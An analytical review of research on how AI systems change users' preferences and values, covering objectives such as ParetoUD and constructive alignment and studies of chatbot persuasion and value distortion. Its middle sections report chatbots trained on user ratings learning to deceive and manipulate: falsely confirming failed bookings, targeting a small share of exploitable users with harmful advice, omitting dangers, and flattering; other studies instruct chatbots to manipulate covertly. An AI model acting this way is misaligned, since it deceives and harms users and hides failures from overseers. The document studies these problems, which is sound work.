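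Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot training can resemble final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered them or hidden something from them. These comparisons assume, among other simplifications, that a system can infer a user's cognitive state from their history.

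Optimizing for initial reward seems safer because the system gains nothing by making users easier to please, but it can still lead the system to change a user's preferences in a way that harms them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would come to hate it if he became one. A system serving his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then score every step at −10.

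Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence only when it is "unambiguously desirable". A plan must score at least as well as doing nothing by every view the person could come to have. The system also may not choose a plan that passes this test if another passing plan is better by some view and worse by none. By Bob's original view, any plan that includes a conspiracy video scores below the +30 for doing nothing, so the system has to leave him alone.

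The rule does sometimes require action. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and a system could talk Taylor into either. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but in both cases would rather have either career than remain undecided. Taylor already agrees with that now, so the system should encourage one of the two careers. Such agreement is rare, though, because the rule lets any view the person could reach block an action, however they might reach it. A service that could talk people out of conspiracy theories would need converted Bob's approval. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can do nothing good by this standard, its designers should reconsider whether to build it.

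### Keeping someone's values as they were

Optimizing for initial reward does the most harm when a user starts with a view they should outgrow. If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist and happens to lose interest, the system will convert him again, because his original self would have wanted that. Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months might not help, since the system would have kept him converted and he would ask for more conspiracy videos. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who approves of his unhealthy habits of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging those habits, even though he would have come to question them on his own.

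The same objective would have been bad for Daniel, who learned to love jazz although it used to put him to sleep. A music service that served his original taste would have had no reason to play him jazz, and some reason to draw him away from the concerts that were changing his mind. An observer would see nothing wrong with his preferences, because they would be the same as before.

Ammann argues that obstructing legitimate change is harmful, just as causing illegitimate change is. Most people would call a society authoritarian if it arbitrarily kept its members from pursuits that might change what they value, because it would deny them the freedom to shape their own lives. People who had to design a society without knowing their own place in it would want to protect that freedom. She also argues, adapting Mill, that because people have often been wrong about what is valuable, they should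 preserve their ability to discover further mistakes.

Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which a simple measure of what someone values gradually replaces the value itself. A student who pursues high grades stops noticing what grades leave out, such as curiosity, and so never finds out that the measure is incomplete, even though nobody has forbidden anything. Software can make this worse by applying the measure more thoroughly than people do. Someone reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing, but software that scores applications by the firm's existing criteria will pass over that candidate every time.

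Her argument is most convincing against a system that steers people back to their old views. It is less convincing against one that suggests nothing new, because a record shop that stocks only folk music doesn't obstruct a customer who can walk to another shop. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on how much someone relies on the system. In Ammann's example, George asks an AI assistant which hobby to take up or which community to join. If he also relies on it to find books, music and friends, and it always works from the values he began with, he has few other places to come across something different.

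Holding someone to an old preference can still be acceptable if they asked to be held to it, as Ulysses did before he heard the sirens, but Charlie never asked anyone to preserve his way of thinking.

### Why shorter planning doesn't solve the problem

Converting Bob costs 100 points at first, so under real-time reward it pays only if the system plans far enough ahead:

| Steps the system plans for | Showing videos throughout | Doing nothing throughout |
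|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +10 |
| 2 | 0 | +20 |
| 3 | +100 | +30 |

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible views, the outcomes of actions are certain and the change of view is irreversible. If the changed person's long-run average score would exceed the best average possible without the change, a system maximising real-time reward will have an influence incentive once it plans far enough ahead. Engineers could therefore try to remove the incentive by making the system plan only a step or two ahead. But this would also rule out welcome influence that takes many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult idea.

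Short planning would not prevent harmful influence that raises a system's score immediately, and can even encourage it. Suppose a reader scores an ordinary news story at 5 and a misleading headline at 10, but once a headline has fooled her she scores everything on the site at 1. A system planning one step ahead will choose the headline. One planning three steps ahead will compare 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 with 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 and choose the news. Avoiding such clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer planning. But a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also plan far enough ahead to raise its total score by making people dependent on it.

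It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's software chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It chose one video at a time, but each prediction depended on everything the user would see afterwards, including videos the software would choose later. The company could retrain the software on the results and release it again. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this loop leads to the same plan as training the system to look far ahead from the start. They add that prediction errors and changes in the audience may prevent this in practice.

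### Training chatbots on users' ratings

Experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that a chatbot can learn to influence users harmfully without planning ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up in conversations of one or two exchanges, with other language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and at first behaved acceptably in almost every setting.

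Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. It agreed strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. When a tool for booking tickets failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when told about one. When users were considering trying something harmful for the first time, it left out the dangers, so more of them went ahead. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

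In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues then cut the share of such users to 2% in the therapy conversations. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave them harmful advice, while treating the other 98% properly. It did so even when those details didn't describe the users as gullible. The model trained with 2% did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a company relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

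The researchers' remedies only partly worked. Adding conventional safety examples, even up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, although it improved the model's test results. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking case the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips instead. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

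These experiments are better evidence about what training can teach a system than about changes in preferences. The users were simulated, partly for ethical reasons, and most already wanted the drugs or held the extreme opinion, so the chatbot only had to agree. The undecided users came to choose differently, but the researchers had designed them to enjoy the harmful act afterwards and rate the chatbot more highly for it, a setup they call unrealistic. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer planning would have made the manipulation worse.

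Later work with real users found milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love Reactions", which users could attach to its messages. Messages like "bye, sending love!" had often received them, so the chatbot began saying goodbye too much. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of responses before this training, 2.0% when the reactions had a moderate weight, and 2.8% when they had a heavy one. Only the heavily weighted version said goodbye repeatedly. Reducing the weight was the most practical remedy the researchers found.

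*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot already in public use, reports that predicted thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often didn't rate a useful clarifying question and then approved the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to approve at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. The developers now use these predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate responses. This reduces the pressure to please users but doesn't remove it, because responses that users would probably like still have an advantage. Neither team reports the kind of manipulation found in the 2024 experiments, but neither set out to measure whether users' preferences changed.

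### The same numbers in a story of welcome change

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if engineers could remove all these flaws from the ratings and knew exactly how Bob would score everything, they still might not be able to work out from the scores what the system should do. They imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the nudges even when she will be too tired to welcome them.

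Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, with "nudge" in place of "show a video" and "energised" in place of "converted", so the two cases are mathematically identical. Three nudges total +100 by Diana's view at each moment, −300 by her tired view and +300 by her final view. Under any objective that uses only this structure, the AI system should influence both Bob and Diana or neither. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the video service to leave Bob alone, but no such objective supports both choices.

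Some people will reject the verdict on Diana, because she said she didn't want nudges and a trainer that ignores this may be treating her like a child. But the argument requires only one pair of cases with the same numbers that call for different answers. Elsa and Daniel could be that pair instead. Both scored jazz low at first and high later, but Elsa's cult used drugs to make her love it, while Daniel taught himself to.

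A more serious objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts. It doesn't record whether the videos were false, whether Diana could switch the trainer off, or whether either of them would have objected to the method. Engineers could add these facts to the description of each situation, and the two cases would then differ. Carroll and colleagues reply that nobody could gather all the relevant facts for a system used as widely as social media. Even if someone could, the engineers would need to know which facts make a change legitimate before deciding what to record. They would have to judge legitimacy using the tests for information, manipulation and consent, and the mathematics would only apply the results.

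Two features of the model make this omission worse. First, a cognitive state combines beliefs with preferences, so the model can represent the diner who learned of a real outbreak in the same way as one who believed a rival's lie. Second, each reward function scores what the system does but does not explicitly score the change from one view to another. Someone who would like to enjoy exercise, but not through hypnosis, has no direct way to express this. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest letting people score changes between views as well.

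### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran take up that suggestion in their 2026 proposal, which they call constructive alignment. They start from the premise that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so they try to limit the influence instead of preventing it. A system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only by plans that satisfy constraints on how it may change the person. They describe five:

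- *Inner coherence*: the system shouldn't create too much conflict between someone's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end, the person shouldn't regret what happened too much.
- *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from a baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences shouldn't become less accurate.
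- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The proposal improves on Carroll and colleagues' work by representing beliefs separately from preferences. If the conspiracy videos are false, epistemic integrity forbids showing them to Bob, but the trainer can nudge Diana without misleading her. The proposal can therefore distinguish these two cases, which none of the eight objectives could do.

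The constraint has more trouble with true but selective information. The estate agent who told his client about the island's sea view, low rent and friendly neighbours made three of her beliefs more accurate. He never mentioned the distant hospital, so he didn't make her belief about it any less accurate. If the system checks each belief separately, as the constraint is written, his sales talk passes. The system could also check her belief that the island would suit her, but that is partly a value judgment, and Kanwal and Tran intend the constraint to cover only factual error.

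Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since it relies on the view that the person ends up with. Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed into loving philosophical work, would endorse the result. Requiring her values to be coherent wouldn't protect her either, because her new values fit together well. That requirement could even discourage honesty. The manager who gave up on the top job is at peace with her quieter job, and showing her the company's promotion records might revive her ambition, which would then conflict with her contentment. A system that had to keep such conflict low would have a reason to withhold the records.

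Most of the protection for someone like Beth would have to come from bounded influence. This constraint limits the gap between the person's expected preferences and those expected under the baseline, both at each moment and summed over time. Suppose a listener's liking for jazz would stay at 2 out of 10 without a music service, but with the service it rises to 4 in the first month and stays there. The gap is 2 points every month. If the limit on the sum is 20, the service breaks it in the eleventh month, when the sum reaches 22, although the listener's liking for jazz hasn't changed since the first month. Any lasting change will eventually exceed the limit on the sum, while a larger change that soon fades may not.

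As written, the cap on individual gaps limits how far the listener can be from the baseline at any time, however slowly she got there, so patient learners like Daniel would reach it too. Kanwal and Tran nevertheless describe it as a limit on the speed of change. The formula also compares average preferences, so a service equally likely to raise or lower her liking by 2 points would show no gap. Better formulas could fix these faults, but no limit on the size or speed of a change can distinguish good teaching from slow manipulation.

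They criticise ParetoUD for often recommending inaction, which is fair, though Taylor's case shows that it doesn't always. Their proposal avoids that result partly by leaving the hardest choices open. It doesn't specify how to measure conflict or regret, how much of either to allow, or what baseline to use. For a teaching program, they suggest that the right comparison may be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because a system might then have to change those preferences to restore the person's control over their life. The designers would have to decide which changes count as improvements.

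Kanwal and Tran report no experiments. To apply any of the limits, a system would first have to infer a user's preferences and beliefs from what the user says and does. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A program that someone consults once about a train timetable could do without most of them, while a companion that remembers its user and talks to them every day for years would need much stronger guarantees.

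## Measuring how AI systems change what people value

A limit on how far an AI system may change someone's preferences is useful only if somebody can measure the change. Several teams tried to do so in 2025 and 2026, some in experiments with volunteers and one in records of ordinary use. Most compared what people said before and after being influenced. Few asked whether people would have objected to the method of influence, so each study addresses only some of the tests of legitimacy.

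### How much people change by themselves

Moral judgments vary from day to day even when nobody is trying to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each description covered eight facts, such as how many children depended on the patient, how many years of life the transplant would add, and how many violent crimes the patient had committed. Participants made 60 comparisons per session, and six comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

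Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same comparison changed about 6% to 20% of the time on average. Someone who saw a comparison ten times and chose patient A eight times would count as changing their answer 20% of the time. Answers changed most often in comparisons with many competing considerations.

Anyone measuring a chatbot's effect on moral judgments therefore needs a baseline, such as a control group that answers the same questions at the same times without the chatbot's influence. The timing matters because the changes weren't all random. When the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, the models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer of the eight facts, which could reflect careful thought or boredom.

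### A chatbot told to shift moral judgments

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report the most striking result in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After rating each scenario, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. In four of these conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario and secretly tried to change the participant's rating. In the other four, a neutral chatbot discussed a harmless topic, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

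When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating among those 47 fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 participants had rated any of the relevant scenarios low enough to be included. Average ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

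The chatbot's instructions make its effect hard to separate from chance. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, so it pushed towards the middle of the scale. (At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random.) Ratings tend to move that way anyway, through what statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a man's view of the manager varies between 6 and 8 with his mood. If he says 8 on the first day, his next rating will probably be lower even if nobody tries to persuade him. The study also used scenarios chosen because people in a pilot study rated them just below 5 on average, so chance alone would tend to bring extreme ratings back to roughly where the chatbot was pushing them.

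The flat average after the neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, because high ratings may have fallen while low ones rose. The study's main measure of persuasion makes the problem worse. It counts a fall from 8 to 7 as a success, scored +0.125, if the chatbot argued about the scenario, but scores the same fall as −0.125 after a neutral conversation. Identical falls would therefore produce a gap of 0.25 in favour of persuasion.

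Teng and colleagues address regression to the mean in their supplement by splitting the neutral scenarios into those participants first rated above 5 and those they first rated below 5. This is the right comparison, and it shows that ratings changed immediately after the persuasive conversations but not after the neutral ones. The result for the lenient direction is only just significant, however (p = 0.045, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time if there were no effect).

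The check on the two-week result is much weaker. It starts from the second rating instead of the first, and asks whether ratings changed between the end of the conversation and the follow-up. High ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly over those two weeks, while those that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But the neutral ratings may simply have caught up, as in this example, where the second row is invented:

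| Scenarios first rated above 5 | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | 0.67 |
| Neutral conversation (invented) | 7.48 | 7.40 | 6.85 | 0.63 |

These figures fit the pattern in the supplement, yet after two weeks the chatbot would have made almost no difference. Comparing the total fall in the two rows would settle the matter, but the supplement doesn't include that test. The study is good evidence that five minutes of one-sided conversation can change a moral rating, but it doesn't establish that the change lasts.

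The comparison also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from that of thinking about the scenario for five minutes, since participants in the neutral condition spent that time on pets. Participants may also change their ratings without changing their values. For example, if the chatbot suggests that the manager was under pressure from his family, a participant may see him as more forgivable while caring about fairness as much as before.

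The study is more informative about the process. The chatbot's instructions described it as neutral and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing, so its influence meets the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Many of the points it was told to raise are good ones, such as whether the harm could be undone or whether the wrongdoer had alternatives. But the participant's first rating determined which points the chatbot emphasised, much as the estate agent's commission determined which facts about the island his client heard. The chatbot would have argued the other way had the participant chosen 4 instead of 6, which makes this close to a pure case of influence that is indifferent to reasons.

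Teng and colleagues also conclude that the influence went unnoticed, since participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. That is indirect evidence at best, because participants could have felt that way and still known that a chatbot was trying to influence them. It would have been better to ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds, then tell them about its instructions and ask whether they stood by their new ratings.

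### A chatbot told not to persuade

People's values can also shift when the chatbot hasn't been told to argue for a side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults each write advice on three real dilemmas that other people were facing and fill in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. For the second dilemma, the researchers randomly assigned participants either to discuss it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or to read a fixed list of considerations that the same three models had helped to generate. The researchers told the chatbots to act as thinking partners, without recommending a decision or arguing for any value.

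The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, which separates values that serve a person's own interests (personal values), such as achievement, from those that govern relations with others, such as tradition and care. Participants who had talked with a chatbot then put more weight on personal values than those who had only read the list, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the chatbot. A difference of 0.4 would move someone from the middle of the control group to above about 66% of it. By the third dilemma, which participants tackled without a chatbot, the difference had almost disappeared.

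This control group is a better baseline than a conversation about pets because both groups thought about the same dilemma and read AI-generated text about it, so the difference between them comes from the conversation. But the effect faded so quickly that it is hard to call it a change of values, if a value is a lasting standard. Rahman and colleagues think the conversation changed which values were active at the time, while the underlying hierarchy probably stayed the same.

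A temporary shift can still have permanent effects. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take a better job in a city where her partner doesn't want to live. If a conversation makes her career seem more important for an hour and she accepts the job during that hour, her values will soon return to normal, but she will still have moved. The judge should ask whether she would have made the same choice the next morning. The possibility that she wouldn't have is also a reason to sleep on decisions made with a chatbot's help.

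These results and Teng and colleagues' two-week finding could both be sound. Teng's participants rated the same scenarios again and could have remembered an argument about the manager. Rahman's participants faced a new dilemma, so the shift could be detected only if it carried over to a different subject.

Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far their values moved. Rahman and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people wrote with the help of an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The writers' own attitudes moved towards that side, most of them didn't realise it, and warning them made no difference. This is a problem for the test of whether an influence would still work if the influencer disclosed it. The writing assistant would pass because it worked on people who had been told about its bias, even though they couldn't tell how the bias was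 affecting them.

### Changing minds with facts

Some AI persuasion works by giving people information, which seems a much more legitimate way to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran large experiments on which features of a chatbot persuade people about politics. According to the summary in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the amount of factual material in the replies mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual or using larger models. The same paper reports a similar finding from experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, where chatbots persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

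But a reply can contain many factual claims without being accurate. Suppose one reply makes 5 claims, all true, while another makes 20, of which 15 are true and 5 are false. The longer reply contains three times as many true claims, but it is also the only one that misleads. A listener who can't check claims mid-conversation may well find it more convincing. If so, training a chatbot to persuade will reward it for adding claims whether or not they are true, and the developers would have to penalise errors separately.

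Anyone using the information test therefore needs to know how many claims the chatbot made, what share of them were true, and what it left out. A voter who changes her mind after hearing 20 factual claims may be better informed, or she may have been misled by false or selective ones.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used personalised conversations with GPT-4 to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction lasted. Many people would call this change legitimate. Teng and colleagues cite the study alongside their own as evidence that AI systems can reshape what people believe, and both studies do suggest that. But few people who worry about a chatbot that secretly pushes moral ratings up and down will worry as much about one that uses evidence to talk someone out of a false belief.

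A change of preference is belief-driven if it follows from losing a belief that the preference depended on. If a man refuses a vaccine only because he thinks it contains a tracking device, he may want it once a chatbot shows him that it doesn't contain one. To judge the change, we mainly need to check that what the chatbot told him was true and that it didn't hide any facts that mattered.

The size and duration of a preference change don't show whether it was legitimate. Whether a lasting effect is welcome or alarming depends on whether the chatbot corrected an error or introduced one. The reversal check is more useful. A chatbot passes if it shows people accurate evidence regardless of which side the evidence supports. It fails if it would argue for whichever side its owner preferred, even if the owner currently prefers the side that is true.

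### Measuring the method separately from the result

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to measure manipulative methods and their effects separately. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investment and health. Participants stated a view, discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and stated their view again. The chatbot always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to support a policy. In one condition the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they told it only to pursue the goal and not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

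To measure the chatbot's methods, the researchers had another language model check its replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and making people doubt their own perception. They reported the results only for public policy, where they had checked the language model's ratings against human ones. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

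To measure the result, they recorded whether participants' views moved towards the chatbot's goal and whether they acted on them. In the policy experiments, for instance, participants could sign a petition or give up part of their payment to a campaign group, which the researchers had invented. Chatbots told to manipulate didn't always have more effect:

| Topic | Chatbot compared with the cards | Effect of telling it to manipulate |
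|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More effective on most measures, with or without the instruction | No significant difference |
| Investment | More effective on most measures, with or without the instruction | Strengthened more people's existing views, but didn't reverse significantly more |
| Health | Without the instruction, strengthened fewer people's existing views than the cards did | Reversed more people's views |

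On public policy, the chatbot used manipulative tactics more than three times as often but was not detectably more persuasive. Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other people or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

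Judged only by how many minds they changed, the two policy chatbots would look equivalent. A process test distinguishes them, because people subjected to guilt and false promises have a complaint even if they would have changed their minds anyway. But a chatbot that rarely uses any of the eight tactics can still be persuasive enough to deserve scrutiny for what it leaves out.

Both chatbots hid their goal, though, so comparing them doesn't compare manipulation with honest argument. If manipulation is hidden influence, both would count as manipulative. A count of tactics also needs interpretation. A chatbot that warns a voter that a policy would close her local hospital appeals to fear, but on Noggle's account that is manipulative only if the fear is out of proportion to the facts.

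The study is less informative about whether people ended up worse off. The researchers invented the investment funds and food supplements, partly because harming participants would be unethical, so the chatbot had no right answer to lead them away from. They also measured views straight after the conversation, and views about a fund or a policy are very different from lasting values. The results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most comparisons, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

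### Looking for distorted values in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary chatbot use rather than conversations that researchers had arranged for an experiment. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and the team used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's Claude models during one week in December 2025. One model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests to fix computer code, and a stronger model rated the rest.

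They looked for three kinds of distortion: false beliefs about reality, value judgments that aren't authentically the user's own, and actions that don't fit the user's values. Because they could seldom tell someone's values from a transcript, they mainly rated the potential for distortion. For value judgments, this depends on how far the user hands moral decisions to the chatbot and how readily the chatbot makes them. There is no potential for distortion if a user asks whether to leave her partner and the chatbot asks what matters to her in the relationship. The potential is severe if she asks dozens of times whether she is a good person and the chatbot keeps giving a verdict.

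Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgments, 1 in 1,300 for beliefs about reality and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The rate for value judgments implies about 700 severe cases in the sample. Mild cases of each kind occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. In the typical case of moderate or severe potential, users asked for moral verdicts, often about a partner or relative, and the chatbot gave them, calling someone toxic or abusive. Users seldom disagreed with these verdicts.

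These figures measure how often people were exposed to a possible influence, whether or not it changed their values. A woman who asks a chatbot to judge her husband may already have held the opinion it gives. The rubric, the written instructions for the rating model, also excludes conversations in which the chatbot only endorses values the user has already expressed. This is reasonable for detecting new influences, but it misses cases where a chatbot keeps someone's values from developing, like the one that encouraged Charlie's unhealthy habits of thought.

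Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Training a model directly on these ratings could create an incentive to influence users in this way. The comparison can't show what users would have thought of a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

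The researchers also tested a preference model, which is software that scores possible replies during training. They gave it 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgment. Choosing its highest-scoring replies barely changed the share of replies that took over the user's judgment. So the company's training signal appeared less harmful than raw thumbs-up ratings would be, but it didn't correct the problem.

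### Separating moral learning from distortion

For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Sharma and colleagues also asked whether any distortion had actually taken place. Their rubric for value judgments has to separate users whose values a chatbot distorted from users who learned something. It counts a distortion as completed only if the transcript contains clear evidence of two things:

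- The user took on a value or moral stance from the chatbot.
- The user later expressed regret or discomfort about that value, or disowned it, because of the chatbot's influence.

The rubric excludes "genuine moral learning", in which someone reflects on the chatbot's view, makes it part of their own thinking and feels it represents their values. It also excludes people who changed their view because the chatbot corrected a factual mistake, and people who regret an action only because it turned out badly. If the evidence is unclear, the rating model outputs "unknown".

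Suppose a man asks Claude whether he owes his elderly father regular visits, and comes to think that he owes him nothing. The rubric would treat what he writes next like this:

| What the man writes later in the conversation | Rating |
|---|---|
| He let the chatbot talk him into this, and it isn't who he is | Completed distortion |
| He argued with the chatbot, thought it over and has decided for himself | Moral learning |
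| He wishes he hadn't cancelled Sunday's visit, because his sister is angry | Not a distortion of values |
| Nothing more about it | Unknown |

Some of the rubric's signs of learning concern the process, such as whether the user engages actively, pushes back and speaks of having decided, much as Daniel took an active part in coming to love jazz. The rubric also counts clarity or relief about the new view as a sign of legitimate development, but a man whom the chatbot had flattered into contempt for his father might feel great relief too.

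In the 1.5 million conversations, the rating model found no completed distortions of value judgment. It found completed distortions of belief in roughly 720 conversations (0.048%) and of action in roughly 270 (0.018%).

The rubrics set different standards for beliefs and values, so the results don't show that Claude distorts people's beliefs but not their values. A distorted belief counts if it is false and the user either clearly says they now hold it or has acted on it. Most of the users in these cases went on believing, so requiring them to disown the belief would have excluded most of the cases. The rubric does require this for values, which means it can detect only distortions that have already begun to fail. If a chatbot changed someone's values as thoroughly as the dean's brainwashers changed Beth's, the user would be grateful and the rubric would record nothing. Because such a change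 would itself produce approval, later approval is poor evidence that a change was legitimate.

Even people who later regret a change may not say so where the researchers can see it. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they would miss a user who complained in a new conversation or to a friend. Suppose that 1,000 of the conversations had distorted someone's values, that one user in 50 later realised it, and that one in 20 of those returned to the same conversation to say so. The researchers would then expect to find one case, and would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none.

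There is also little evidence that the rating model can recognise completed value distortion. The researchers checked the model's ratings of beliefs and actions against a handful of real examples, but they couldn't find any examples for value judgments. They do report that users in the thumbs-up data gave low ratings to conversations with completed value distortion, so the model evidently flagged some there. But the definition includes regret, so low ratings are unsurprising.

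The rating model found no such complaints in 1.5 million conversations. If it catches every one, users probably disown a value in this way in fewer than about 1 in 500,000 conversations. The result provides almost no evidence about how often values change without a complaint, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of absence.

Dropping the requirement of regret wouldn't solve the problem, because the rubric would then count everyone who learned something from a chatbot. To distinguish learning from illegitimate influence, researchers need evidence from outside the conversation. They could record people's values before they start using a chatbot, randomly assign some of them to a version that declines to give moral verdicts, and question both groups again six months later. A difference between the groups would show how much the verdicts had changed people's values.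 To judge whether the changes were legitimate, the researchers could show participants what the chatbot had said to them and ask whether they would want it to influence a friend in the same way. They could also ask relatives who had known the participants throughout, since a son who has stopped visiting his father may not think to mention it.
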